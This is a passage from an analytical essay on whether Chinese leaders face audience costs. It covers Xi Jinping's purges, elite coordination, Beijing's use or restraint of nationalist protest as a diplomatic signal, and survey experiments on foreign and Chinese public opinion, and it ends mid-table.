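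Corruption charges can be true and still serve this purpose. Where many officials have taken bribes or traded favours, investigators can find grounds against a large share of them, so the leadership must choose whom to investigate. Every official then has a reason to avoid conversations that a colleague might report. In stag hunt terms, the drive makes a failed move against the leader more dangerous and lowers each official's confidence that others would join one. It hides nothing from foreigners, who can read the announcements.

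Xi's control of appointments changed what officials stand to lose. At the 2022 congress he took a third term and filled the Standing Committee with allies, several of whom had worked under him in the provinces. Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, two senior figures with followings of their own, left it at 67, although the old age rule would have let them stay. In an interview with Marquis (2023), *Victor Shih on 'coalitions of the weak' and how China is ruled*, the political scientist Victor Shih applied his theory of such coalitions to the new Standing Committee. He argues that no dictator can rule entirely alone, but he can choose partners who are too weak to replace him. Shih developed the idea from Mao's last years, when Mao promoted people with tainted records or narrow support. Such officials would have little to gain from the leader's fall, and some would probably fall with him.

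Esarey and Han recount in *The Xi Jinping Effect* that in March 2018 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, amended the constitution to remove presidential term limits. The change mattered less in law than the attention it attracted would suggest, because the presidency carries little power of its own, and the two posts that do, general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission, never had a formal limit. But it removed a date by which officials could expect Xi to leave. When everyone expects a leader to go in a particular year, officials can begin to gather around his successor, and none of them has to take the first step against him. Without a date or an heir, they have nothing obvious to coordinate on. Officials could learn almost nothing from the vote, 2,958 to 2, about how many of their colleagues privately objected.

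*China in Xi's "New Era"*, by Shirk, describes a return to personalistic rule under Xi. Communist parties in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had moved towards collective leadership before China did, and they lost power. Shirk argues that Xi moved away from collective leadership to keep his own party from losing power too.

### The purge of the Central Military Commission

The army is the one organisation that could remove Xi by force, and he has dismissed most of its high command. The 2022 congress appointed a seven-member military commission chaired by Xi. Three of its generals had lost their posts by the end of 2025. On 28 August 2026 the authorities removed two more, Zhang Youxia (the second in command) and Liu Zhenli (the chief of staff). AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that this left only two active members, Xi and General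 Zhang Shengmin, who had earlier run the military's discipline inspection commission.

On 21 September the Politburo expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu from the party. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), investigators found that they had taken enormous bribes in return for promotions, been disloyal and dishonest to the party, and "formed self-serving cliques". The last charge is relevant to Weeks's theory, because a successful move against a leader requires officers who trust one another and help one another's careers, and the party treats forming such a group as an offence in itself.

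The purge extends well beyond the army. Loo (2026), in *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*, reported that the Central Committee's fifth plenum, a four-day closed meeting that ended on 29 October, confirmed 33 expulsions. Those expelled included Ma Xingrui, a former Politburo member, and Liu Jianchao, a former head of the party's international department. Only 279 full and alternate members attended, down from 315 a year earlier and the lowest turnout at a plenum in decades. Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore estimated that the party had expelled about a fifth of the full members. All of them had gained or kept their seats at the 2022 congress, after ten years of Xi's anti-corruption campaign.

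These removals clearly make coordination harder, because they remove the people with the rank to organise it and frighten the rest. Their effect on incentives is less obvious. The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) noted that Zhang Youxia was a close ally of Xi, but the alliance did not protect him. If officials conclude that keeping quiet no longer protects them, they have less reason to do nothing.

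In the earlier stag-hunt example, an official who risked prison or death had to be at least five sixths (83%) sure that his colleagues would act. Suppose that the chance of being purged anyway lowers the value of lying low from 2 to −1. With the other payoffs unchanged, he now joins if 4*p* − 8(1 − *p*) is greater than −1, which requires *p* to be above seven twelfths (58%). That is still a lot of confidence to have in colleagues he dare not talk to. But a purge that reaches loyalists gives officials reasons both to join and to hold back, and nobody outside the leadership knows which effect is larger.

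### What the data sets can say

A contributor to the ISSF roundtable on Weeks's book noted that she generally classifies China after 1976, the year of Mao's death, as a machine, meaning a civilian regime whose elites can constrain the leader. He inferred that China was unlikely to start dangerous military disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. That forecast depends on the classification being accurate, and classifications change slowly. In the data set that Barbara Geddes later built with two colleagues, China is a party regime from 1949 onwards, which puts Mao at the height of his power in the same category as Hu Jintao.

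Yearly scores of personalism would do better, but most end too early to cover Xi. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) used six measures of personalism to study economic growth, and such data generally run only from 1960 to 2010. They name Xi and Vladimir Putin as rulers who have systematically removed institutional checks, but this is a premise in their introduction. They did not measure it for Xi, since their data end two years before he took over. They also warn that power can shift gradually, which makes any line between "institutionalised" and "personalist" partly arbitrary. Different data sets could therefore classify China differently without any of them being wrong.

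V-Dem, a research institute that scores political systems, has an index that covers Xi's rule and measures how far a government portrays its leader as having extraordinary abilities. *China's 'Historical Resolution' celebrating Xi Jinping* (Jadeja 2022) shows that China's score was very high under Mao, fell a long way after him, and came close to Mao's level again in 2017. The index measures propaganda rather than power, and a weak leader might also promote a flattering image of himself. The propaganda is still relevant to coordination among officials, because compulsory praise hides what they really think.

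None of these sources gives a current score for whether Chinese elites could remove Xi, so the case for calling China personalist rests on events. On Geddes's tests of who controls the security apparatus and access to high office, China looks much closer to personalist rule in 2026 than it did in 2010.

### Strong, limited or frightened?

Observers draw opposite conclusions from the same purges. Chen takes the plenum's approval of the expulsions as a sign that the whole party has endorsed Xi's campaign, which prepares the ground for a fourth term. Others think Xi would not have purged his own appointees unless he feared them.

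Invented numbers can illustrate why they disagree. Suppose a foreign government initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Xi is constrained, meaning that his colleagues could remove him. If a dominant leader has a 40% chance of carrying out a purge this large, and a constrained leader only 10% because his colleagues would block it, then seeing the purge should lower the government's estimate that Xi is constrained to 20%. But if dominant leaders rarely bother with such purges (20%), while constrained leaders often need them to deal with dangerous rivals (40%), the same purge should raise the estimate to 67%. The government sees the same announcements from Beijing in both cases, but reaches different estimates because it starts with a different theory of why leaders purge.

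The insecurity reading is probably partly right about motive, since Xi had little reason to destroy his own high command if he trusted it. But he removed the generals, and no one stopped him. Whatever threat Zhang Youxia posed in 2025 is much smaller now. The risk of a coup also creates an audience cost only if breaking a promise increases that risk. A plotter may strike because he expects to be arrested next, and he would have the same reason to strike whether or not Xi had kept his word abroad.

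The party arguably still limits Xi, who continues to put major decisions through its procedures. According to Xinhua's notice, the Politburo's expulsion of the two generals needed confirmation by the Central Committee, which gave it at the plenum. Anthony Saich of Harvard, whom Loo quotes, thinks Xi controls the political centre but remains frustrated by local officials who feign compliance or do nothing. Xi complained in January about "two-faced" officials who applaud directives and then ignore them.

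These limits on Xi are real, but they do not create audience costs. Officials can undermine a policy by delaying it without punishing the leader who announced it. A committee that has confirmed every expulsion put to it has not shown that it could refuse one. On present evidence, it is hard to identify a group of Chinese officials who could safely agree among themselves to punish Xi for going back on his word.

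### The end of zero-Covid

If any group could still punish Xi, the end of China's zero-Covid policy gave it an occasion to do so. The policy aimed to stop every outbreak through mass testing and lockdowns, and it was closely associated with Xi. In October 2022 he defended it before the party congress as an all-out people's war that had put lives first. In late November crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities protested against the lockdowns, and some protesters in Shanghai called on him to step down. On 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions, although it was winter and many old people were not fully vaccinated. The virus infected most of the population within about two months. The government reported roughly 60,000 deaths in hospitals over the first five weeks, while outside estimates of the full toll ran to more than a million.

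No top leader was visibly punished over zero-Covid. In February 2023 the Politburo Standing Committee declared a decisive victory over the epidemic. In March the National People's Congress gave Xi a third term as president with no votes against, and Li Qiang, who had run Shanghai during its two-month lockdown, became premier. Punishment can come late, as it did for Khrushchev, whose colleagues removed him two years after the Cuban missile crisis. But four years after zero-Covid ended, Xi is still in power and has removed many of his colleagues.

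This counts against the idea that a sharp, public change of course puts Xi in danger, but it is a poor test of audience costs. Many citizens and officials wanted the lockdowns to end, and their relief may have outweighed any annoyance at the inconsistency. The government never admitted to a reversal and said it was "optimising" its measures. The timing also favoured Xi, who had chosen a new leadership only weeks earlier. And because zero-Covid was a domestic policy, ending it did not embarrass China in front of a foreign government that had relied on it. A leader with weaker control might have suffered for the same decision, or might have foreseen the trouble and never tied himself so closely to the policy.

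### What the 2027 congress could reveal

The next party congress will meet in the second half of 2027, and most analysts expect it to give Xi a fourth term, which would end in 2032, when he would be 79. Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) describes him as preparing for that term with no heir and a leadership thinned by his purges.

Both Hu and Xi became vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission some years before they took over, a visible sign that they were the heirs. A similar appointment in 2027 would make Xi somewhat easier to punish by giving officials someone else to support, so he has an obvious reason to avoid it. The commission's new members will also matter, because Xi has most of its seats to fill.

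| Reading of Xi's position | What it leads one to expect in 2027 | What it implies for his promises to foreign governments |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant: elites cannot punish him | A fourth term, no heir, vacancies filled by dependants | Elites add no cost to a breach, so a promise lasts as long as it suits him |
| Limited: the party can still punish him | An heir, or high posts for people with their own following | A promise gains credibility if senior colleagues would object to a breach |
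| Insecure: he fears removal | No heir, and further purges of recent appointees | A breach might cost him a great deal, but foreigners cannot tell when or with whom |

The congress can test the second reading better than it can distinguish between the other two, since a dominant leader and a frightened one could both refuse to name an heir. The difference between those two matters little to foreign governments in practice. Weeks's visibility condition is easy to meet, but outsiders who cannot tell which officials might punish Xi, or whether any still can, have little reason to believe that the threat of punishment will hold him to a promise.

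A long tenure could make Xi's promises more believable even if no one at home can punish him, because a leader who expects to govern until 2032 will have to deal with the foreign governments he deceives. A leader who is about to retire can leave that to his successor. Xi's concentrated power should also make it easier for him to overrule a ministry or an army that wants to break an agreement.

Even so, lower officials may fail to carry out a promise that Xi fully intends to keep. Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt of the University of Zurich told Loo that Chinese officials now face punishment both for mistakes and for inaction, so they concentrate on documenting their work and reporting the numbers their superiors want. An official ordered to stop a programme would have a strong reason to report that it had stopped, and Xi might be no more able than a foreign government to check whether this was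 true.

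## How does Beijing use or restrain nationalist protest to signal its intentions?

If few officials can punish Xi, the other possible audience is the public. Citizens can protest, and a protest against a foreign government may turn against their own. Jessica Chen Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argued that Chinese leaders can use this danger in diplomacy. They can let nationalists protest to show a foreign government that backing down would be risky for them, or stop a protest to show that they will accept political damage at home for better relations.

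Deng Xiaoping had made a similar claim in 1987, when he told Japanese officials that if relations got any worse, it would become impossible to control Chinese students. His statement alone was weak evidence, since any government that wants a concession can say that its people will accept nothing less. It was also doubtful, because two years later Deng ordered the crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests. Weiss (2008) begins *Powerful Patriots*, the dissertation behind her later work, with this puzzle. She argues that foreigners can learn more from what a leader does when people try to protest than from what he says about them.

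### Why a crowd can make a government more believable

Protests in an authoritarian state tend to grow once they start. The first people to march take a considerable risk. If the police leave them alone, others conclude it is safe to join, and people who came to denounce Japan may discover they share complaints about their own government. Chinese students protested against Japan in 1985, and by 1986 students were calling for democracy. Party leaders also know that the two previous Chinese regimes, the Qing dynasty and the Kuomintang, fell to popular movements that accused them of weakness towards foreigners.

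Protests are easiest to stop before they start, when the police need only detain a few organisers. Once marches have spread to many cities, stopping them takes much more force and makes the government appear to side with foreigners against patriots.

Suppose giving way in a dispute would do the Chinese leadership 4 units of harm, and a long standoff would do 6. Without protests, the leadership would rather give way. Protests add to the harm of giving way, because the leadership must also disperse the crowds or risk their anger.

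| Stage of the protest | Extra cost of giving way | Total cost of giving way | Cost of a standoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protest | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| One small crowd, first day | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Crowds in many cities, second week | 5 | 9 | 6 |

Once the protest adds more than 2 to the audience cost of giving way, the leadership prefers a standoff. A foreign government that understands this has a reason to offer a concession. The decision to let the crowd gather is also evidence of the leadership's resolve, because leaders who planned to give way all along would have had little reason to accept an avoidable risk of unrest.

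The foreign government must also care what happens to the Chinese leadership. Weiss assumes that it usually prefers the current leaders to the more belligerent ones who might replace them. Weiss (2012), in *Nationalism and Anti-Japan Demonstrations in China*, gives the example of the Japanese prime minister Yasuhiro Nakasone. After the 1985 protests, he stopped visiting the Yasukuni Shrine, which honours Japan's war dead, including 14 Class A war criminals. He explained that he had wanted to protect Hu Yaobang, the reformist general secretary, from his conservative critics. The party elders removed Hu in 1987 anyway.

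Officials who have ordered people to march can easily send them home, so a foreign government that knows a protest was staged learns nothing from it about China's resolve. In practice, real and manufactured anger are hard to separate. Weiss quotes the memoir of Condoleezza Rice, George W. Bush's national security adviser and later secretary of state. Rice thought that Beijing stirred up nationalism through state media and then "reacted to the very passions it had created". Anger that began as propaganda could still constrain Chinese leaders. But when the government uses approved slogans and police escorts to keep a protest safe, it also makes the protest look less sincere.

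A government that suppresses nationalist protest can be accused of being both unpatriotic and undemocratic, and it loses the bargaining leverage the protest would have given it. It would have little reason to accept either if it were set on confrontation, so suppression suggests that it is not. This inference fails if the government would have banned the protest anyway because it fears crowds of any kind, or if the police can stop protests so easily that a ban does the government no harm.

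In Weiss's mechanism, unlike Fearon's, a leader can face a penalty for conceding even if he has made no threat. Protesters want a hard line and would object to a concession whatever he had said before, so much of the penalty is for the concession itself. The penalty may also take the form of having to send in the police, even if he loses no support for having bluffed.

Allowing and suppressing a protest also differ in when they hurt the government. A leadership that allows a protest accepts an immediate risk of unrest, which resembles a sunk cost, and ties its hands by making a later concession more damaging. Suppressing a protest is mainly a sunk cost. Once the police have sent the students back to campus, the government has taken the damage and can still break its word to the foreign government. Suppression can therefore show good intentions during a crisis, but it gives much weaker support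 to a lasting promise, such as a pledge of restraint on AI.

### The Belgrade bombing, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had hit the wrong building, but many people in China did not believe this. Protests broke out across the country. According to Weiss's testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, *China's Maritime Disputes in the East and South China Seas* (2013), protesters nearly overran the American embassy in Beijing on the first night and set fire to the consul general's residence in Chengdu.

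The government moved to take control on the second day. Hu Jintao, then vice-president, went on television to support lawful protest and warn against excesses. The authorities provided buses for students and organised the march routes.

A senior American diplomat who had served at the embassy described these events to Weiss ten years later. The diplomat thought Chinese officials had not realised how angry people were, and that some of the anger was turning towards the Chinese government. By this account, officials then decided to join the students and drive them to the American embassy, because students left to themselves might have stopped in Tiananmen Square and criticised the party.

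This is close to what the theory requires. An American official believed the protesters were sincere and posed some danger to the government that had let them march. But the buses also weakened the signal, because many American commentators saw them as evidence that the government had staged the protest, rather than that it was worried, as the diplomat believed. Weiss accepts that such visible guidance can make a protest seem less spontaneous, even if it began without official help.

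It is harder to say what the protests achieved. President Clinton apologised and the United States later paid compensation, but it would probably have done both without the protests, because it had bombed the embassy by accident. The case is better evidence that the protests affected what some Americans believed about China than that they changed American policy.

### The EP-3 collision, 2001

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea, killing the Chinese pilot. The American plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the authorities held its 24 crew members for eleven days.

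Students again wanted to demonstrate, but this time the authorities told them to stay on campus and the media to tone down coverage. George W. Bush had taken office less than three months earlier, and Weiss argues that Beijing wanted to protect a fragile relationship with his administration. The two governments negotiated a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission, and China released the crew.

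The best evidence of how Americans read the ban comes from John Keefe, special assistant to the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher. Keefe recalled that the Chinese government had forbidden students to demonstrate and repeatedly stressed that the collision should not become a major affair in US-China relations. Chinese officials could have given that assurance whatever they intended, but the ban made it more believable because they were accepting criticism from their own nationalists to keep the dispute small.

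Keefe's account shows that the American embassy noticed China's restraint, but not how much that restraint affected Bush's decisions. China was also holding 24 Americans while it demanded an apology, so its signals were not purely reassuring.

A comparison of the two crises also cannot isolate the effect of protest. The embassy attack killed three people and may have caused more anger than the collision at sea, which would have made protest harder to contain. The crises occurred under different American presidents and at different stages of U.S.-China relations. The two cases support Weiss's account of how protest and its suppression can work as signals, but they cannot show how often such signals work.

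### The record from 1985 to 2012

Weiss's 2014 book, also called *Powerful Patriots*, applies the theory to protests against Japan and the United States between 1985 and 2012. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2014), her research included more than 14 months of fieldwork and over 170 interviews with activists, protesters, officials and analysts. She studied protests that the authorities prevented as well as those that took place. Including the prevented protests avoids part of the selection problem that makes audience costs hard to find, because researchers can't learn about suppression from visible protests alone.

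Several of the disputes were over uninhabited islands in the East China Sea that Japan controls and calls the Senkaku, and that China claims as the Diaoyu.

| Year | Dispute | How the authorities handled street protest | What happened in the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Nakasone's visit to Yasukuni | Allowed it | Nakasone made no further visits |
| 1990, 1996 | Lighthouses built by Japanese activists on the islands | Prevented it | Japan declined to recognise the lighthouses |
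| 1999 | Belgrade embassy bombing | Allowed it, then managed it | The United States apologised and paid compensation |
| 2001 | EP-3 collision | Prevented it | The two sides agreed on a letter of regret |
| 2005 | Japan's bid for a permanent UN Security Council seat | Allowed it for about three weeks | The proposal never came to a vote |
| 2010 | Arrest of a Chinese fishing captain near the islands | Limited it in September, tolerated some of it in October | Japan released the captain before the larger protests |
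| 2012 | Japan's purchase of three of the islands | Allowed it in more than 200 cities | Japan completed the purchase |

The 2005 protests began when activists in China and overseas organised an online petition against Japan's bid. China's main internet portals soon took it up, which suggested official support. Police in major cities knew of the planned marches and did not prevent them. They evidently expected trouble, because they told leading nationalist activists to stay at home and warned Japanese diplomats to move their cars.

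After about three weeks the government ended the protests and prevented others that activists had planned for the May holiday. Weiss thinks this would have been much harder if the government could not have claimed success. It had taken a tougher position against the Japanese bid, and Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi had apologised for Japan's wartime conduct at a summit in Indonesia. International support for quick reform of the Security Council also faded. However, Brazil, Germany and India were seeking seats in the same proposal, and many governments had their own reasons to oppose it. The protests may have helped China justify its position without deciding the outcome.

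The authorities then held nationalists back for several years while relations with Japan improved. They kept activists under surveillance during visits by Japanese prime ministers. In 2008, after the two governments agreed to develop gas resources together, the authorities told a nationalist website that it must shut down unless it deleted an open letter accusing the government of sacrificing Chinese interests. Opposition to the agreement remained, but these measures showed that the government was willing to override it.

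Beijing's response to the arrest of the fishing captain in September 2010 was more confusing. The authorities allowed small demonstrations but prevented larger ones on 18 September, the anniversary of Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931. They closed a leading nationalist web forum and summoned activists for talks with the police. Japan's foreign minister, Seiji Maehara, later said that Tokyo had received credible assurances that Beijing was working to calm the protests. Yet Japan extended the captain's detention the day after the anniversary. China reportedly halted exports of rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need, and arrested four Japanese employees of a construction company. Japan released the captain on 24 September. China had secured his release through economic and legal pressure, and the protests had contributed very little.

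This episode may have contributed to Japan's miscalculation two years later. In 2012 the Japanese government planned to buy three of the islands from their private owner, partly to stop the nationalist governor of Tokyo from buying and developing them. Japanese officials expected protests but thought Beijing would contain them, as it had in 2010. Nearly sixty anti-Japanese demonstrations took place across China after activists from Hong Kong and Japan landed on the islands in mid-August. On 9 September President Hu Jintao personally warned Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda against the purchase. Japan announced the next day that it would go ahead.

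Protests followed in more than 125 cities on 18 September alone. Protesters in Qingdao set fire to a Panasonic factory and destroyed a Toyota dealership. Noda admitted that the reaction was bigger than he had expected. If Weiss is right about why Noda misjudged it, every time Beijing stops a protest to reassure a foreign government, it also shows that it can stop protests, which makes its next claim to be constrained by public anger less convincing.

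Weiss wrote during the protests that China's intentions were becoming harder to discern, because social media helped people organise and police tactics varied from city to city. Marches in Beijing and Shanghai were fairly orderly, while those in many smaller cities turned violent. A foreign observer could conclude that Beijing had lost control, or had kept it only where foreign journalists were most likely to be watching.

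### Other explanations for the same protests

Some scholars think the government allows nationalist protests because it cannot stop them, or is afraid to be seen trying. Others think it encourages them to direct citizens' frustration at foreigners instead of the party. A third group attributes them to rivalry inside the regime, with one faction or ministry using public anger against another.

Weiss replies that these theories may explain why protests happen, but they have trouble explaining why the government so often prevents them. In October 2010, schools in Changsha made students attend extra weekend classes to keep them away from a planned protest, and police in other cities detained organisers. A government that can do this can usually stop protests. Shi Yinhong, a Chinese expert on relations with Japan, similarly said that the demonstrations that month would not have happened if the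 government had resolutely opposed them.

Allowing anti-foreign protest so that citizens can vent their anger is also dangerous. Some marchers in 2010 carried banners about high housing costs and multiparty competition, and in 2012 some attacked government offices and demanded unpaid wages. Weiss adds that turning public attention to a foreign dispute does a government little good unless it can eventually show a diplomatic success or tough countermeasures.

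She objects to theories of elite rivalry because factions always compete, while the government permits protests only sometimes. This is a fair criticism of the general theories, but it does not rule out rivalry in a particular case. The 2012 protests took place weeks before Xi replaced Hu as party leader. Many marchers carried portraits of Mao, which led to speculation that they supported Bo Xilai, a disgraced politician who had used Maoist symbols in his campaigns.

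The record of suppression shows that the government usually has a choice, but not that leaders make it with foreign governments in mind. They might instead allow protests only when they feel secure at home. In 1990, a year after Tiananmen, they had good reason to ban any large gathering, whatever they wanted from Japan. But concern about domestic stability cannot easily explain why they allowed huge student protests in 1999, a few weeks before the tenth anniversary of the crackdown. Either they thought the diplomatic message was worth the risk, or people were too angry to stop.

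In the review *Weiss, Powerful Patriots*, Yana Zuo praises the book's detail but finds its overall argument unconvincing. Weiss argues at several points that if Beijing had wanted to send a stronger signal of resolve, it could have been more lenient towards protesters. Zuo objects that governments can show firmness in other ways, including military manoeuvres and economic sanctions. The events of September 2010 support this objection. A ban on protest does not reliably show that Beijing is ready to compromise, so foreign governments have to interpret it alongside China's other actions.

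### From street protest to online anger

No anti-foreign street protests in China since 2012 have been as large as that year's. The government has relied more on online nationalism, which it can encourage or restrain through official statements, prominent commentators and censorship. In 2008 Hu Jintao introduced "public opinion channelling", the idea that the authorities should steer public feeling in useful directions. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, a 2023 report by the political scientist Andrew Chubb, compares the system to a dam with hundreds of sluice gates that officials can open to different degrees.

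During a 2012 standoff with the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea, threatening editorials in state media prompted a wave of online calls for war. During a 72-day military standoff with India in 2017, China issued more than twenty official statements, and state media warned that the public was losing patience. After a deadly border clash with India in 2020, however, Beijing tried to limit public attention.

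By Weiss's logic, allowing angry posts and keeping a clash quiet are weaker signals than allowing or stopping street protests. Censors can delete posts more easily than police can clear a city centre, so a leadership takes less risk by allowing them. Keeping a clash quiet is also less risky than stopping a crowd that already knows about it. A foreign government may welcome the silence, but it does not see Beijing risk much to maintain it.

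The visit of Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, to Taiwan in August 2022 shows how far official media can raise public expectations without street protests. Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, note that Chinese officials had threatened serious consequences for months and that an editor of a state-run tabloid had suggested that Pelosi's plane might be shot down. After the plane landed safely, many Chinese social media users complained that their government had done too little.

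China then held large military exercises around Taiwan. Its ships and aircraft crossed the centre line of the Taiwan Strait, which both sides had used to keep their forces apart, as a speaker explained in *The Military Dimensions of the Fourth Taiwan Strait Crisis*, a discussion at the Washington think tank CSIS. Some foreign observers thought the exercises demonstrated resolve, while others noticed that China had stopped well short of what its commentators had threatened.

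There were no mass street protests in mainland Chinese cities during the visit, which was consistent with earlier practice. According to ChinaFile's *Powerful Patriots*, a summary of Weiss's book, the authorities had never allowed protests over Taiwan up to 2014, although nationalists care about that issue most. Covid controls also made any gathering difficult in 2022, so the lack of crowds is weak evidence of what Beijing wanted Washington to think.

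The dispute with Japan that began in November 2025 is a better test, because Covid was no longer a factor and Beijing had allowed protests against Japan before. On 7 November Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that an emergency over Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japan to use force to defend a partner. CSIS's *Escalating Japan-China Tensions* (2025) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said Japan had crossed a red line. China discouraged travel to Japan, restricted seafood imports and cancelled Japanese concerts and films.

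Yet two weeks after the remark, Nikkei Asia's *Xi Jinping hesitates to draw double-edged sword of anti-Japan protests* (2025) reported that no major anti-Japanese protest had taken place. In December, Bloomberg's *Xi reins in nationalism as Chinese consumers embrace Japan goods* (2025) found that the authorities were still avoiding measures that might inflame the public beyond their control. Customers in Shanghai waited up to 14 hours for a table at a new branch of a Japanese sushi chain. Hu Xijin, a former newspaper editor known for his nationalism, called for firmness and rationality in what might be a long struggle.

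A year later the dispute was still unresolved. *1 Year On, China Maintains Hard-Line Stance against Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported some signs of a softer attitude in Beijing but no dialogue between the two governments. *A Parallel World Amid Diplomatic Stalemate* (Toda Peace Institute, 2026) noted that people were describing relations as the worst since normalisation in 1972, and that the situation invited comparison with autumn 2012.

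Although the streets were quiet, Beijing kept up the pressure through trade, travel and military activity, much as Zuo's argument would predict. The lack of protest was therefore not a sign that it wanted a compromise. This is consistent with Weiss's theory, in which leaders weigh the diplomatic value of protest against its danger at home. That danger was probably greater in 2025 than in 2012. The economy was weaker, and the zero-Covid protests three years earlier had shown how quickly complaints about one issue could become calls for Xi to step down. But if danger at home can explain a ban on protests whatever the government's intentions abroad, foreigners can learn less about those intentions from the ban.

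It is also unclear how many people wanted to march. The Strategist's *China’s anti-Japan sentiment is rising, but it’s nothing new* (2025) described hostility to Japan as rising since 2023 but unlikely to exceed its 2013 peak. An analyst quoted by Bloomberg thought most Chinese people found the quarrel over Takaichi's words rather abstract. If few people were trying to protest, the government gave up little by restraining protest.

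Xi's tighter control weakens both of Weiss's signals. The more easily police can clear a crowd, the less Beijing risks by allowing a protest and the less it sacrifices by preventing one. The zero-Covid protests showed that the party had not removed the danger altogether. They may also have made permitting a large protest a more striking signal, because foreign governments would wonder why Xi had taken the risk.

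### Do foreigners believe the signal?

In the Asia Society report, Chubb used a 2022 survey to test how people in other countries respond to Chinese nationalism. It drew 10,852 responses from 11 countries, including Japan, India, Vietnam and Australia. Most respondents read about an accidental collision between a Chinese government ship and one from their own country in disputed waters. Those in India and Kazakhstan read about a clash on the land border. In both scenarios, the two governments had kept the crisis secret, and China was privately threatening economic punishment and military force.

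Respondents estimated how likely China was to use force, to impose economic punishment and to eventually back down. They then learned that China had made the crisis public, along with one of three further developments: an official threat, a wave of online calls for war, or mass street protests. They then answered the same questions again.

After China went public, 43% of respondents overall raised their estimate of its resolve and 39% lowered it. Respondents generally thought China less likely to back down and more likely to impose economic punishment, but more of them lowered than raised their estimate of the chance that it would use force.

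Street protests persuaded respondents that China would not back down, as Weiss's theory predicts, but were less effective than official threats or online anger at persuading them that it would escalate. Respondents in Australia, New Zealand and South Korea seemed to regard protests as a safety valve that made war less likely. Vietnamese respondents tended to treat online anger as a bluff but took street protests more seriously, which fits the idea that a riskier signal is more credible. Chubb suggests that living under a Leninist party-state may have taught Vietnamese respondents how such governments manipulate opinion online.

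Every respondent in the survey received one of the three pieces of news, so no group answered twice without learning anything new. Some people change their answers when they see the same question again, which may partly explain the small gap between 43% and 39%. Comparisons between the three kinds of news are more reliable, but they do not separate the effect of a protest from the effect of China making the crisis public.

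Diplomats and analysts may react differently from ordinary citizens, so Chubb put similar questions to 799 international affairs experts in nine countries for *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* (2024). The experts took Chinese public opinion much more seriously than the citizens had.

| | Citizens, 2022 | Experts, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 10,852 in 11 countries | 799 in 9 countries |
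| Chance that China uses force | More lowered than raised their estimates | Rose |
| Chance of economic punishment | Generally rose | Rose |
| Chance that China does not back down | Rose | Rose |
| Main effect on preferred policy | Support for a tougher response | Support for a tougher response |

American experts were initially the most confident that China would back down. After public opinion was added to the scenario, American, British and Australian experts were more likely than those in the six Asian countries to raise their estimates of Chinese resolve. This supports the first half of Weiss's argument, that people who follow international affairs can read Chinese nationalism as a sign of resolve.

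The evidence supports the second half of Weiss's argument less well, that a foreign government has more reason to make concessions when it sees the danger of escalation. In both surveys, Chinese nationalism was more likely to provoke people than to make them cautious. Among citizens, nearly 20% became more supportive of sending military reinforcements and 17% less supportive, so the average shift was small. Street protests were less provocative than official threats or online anger. Respondents in Japan and the Philippines moved somewhat towards compromise. A foreign government might still concede against the wishes of its public, as Japan's did when it released the fishing captain, but appearing to back down hurt that government badly in domestic politics.

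In a 2026 article, Chubb and three colleagues returned to the 2022 survey project, this time with 13,051 respondents. They analysed only the first set of answers, given while the crisis was still secret, so they did not test the effect of nationalism. Their results help explain why people disagree so much about Chinese signals. On average, respondents put the chance that China would use force at 64% and the chance that it would back down at 47%.

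People who thought China was militarily or economically powerful also tended to see it as resolved. Feelings about China predicted perceived resolve about as strongly. Respondents who felt cold towards China gave it a 41% chance of backing down, compared with 55% among those who felt warm. The data cannot show which came first, since people may dislike China because they think it will not compromise. Either way, as Chubb and colleagues point out, the people most likely to perceive resolve already view China negatively, so a successful display of resolve may harden opposition to a compromise.

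None of this research tests whether suppressing a protest reassures anyone. Chubb's respondents saw China encourage or permit nationalism but never restrain it. The evidence for reassurance comes mainly from cases such as the EP-3 collision, in which American officials had direct contact with their Chinese counterparts and knew what the students wanted to do. Distrustful observers may be harder to reassure. Chubb and colleagues cite earlier work by Joshua Kertzer and others, who found that people with a negative view of a country were more likely to overlook its signals of cooperative intent.

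## Do Chinese citizens disapprove when their government breaks its word?

The people who marched against Japan in 2012 wanted a hard line whether or not their government had committed to one, so their anger is weak evidence of whether Chinese citizens mind a broken commitment in itself. Survey experiments like Tomz's come closer to measuring this inconsistency penalty.

Li and Chen (2021), in *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime*, ran experiments of this kind on 5,375 Chinese adults in 2014 and 2015. They concluded that the Chinese government faces substantial disapproval both for empty threats and for broken promises. The percentages below come from their 2018 preprint, which has the same number of respondents and the same main conclusions as the published article.

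### Empty threats

In February and October 2014, Xiaojun Li and Dingding Chen gave 3,261 people a Chinese version of the scenario that Michael Tomz used in the United States. One country invaded another, and China either stayed out or committed itself to pushing the invader back and then gave up. The commitment ranged from a verbal threat to fighting in which Chinese soldiers died. The table shows how many more respondents disapproved in each case than when China stayed out.

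| What China did before backing down | February, points | October, points | Both, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a verbal threat | 5.6 | 14 | 12 |
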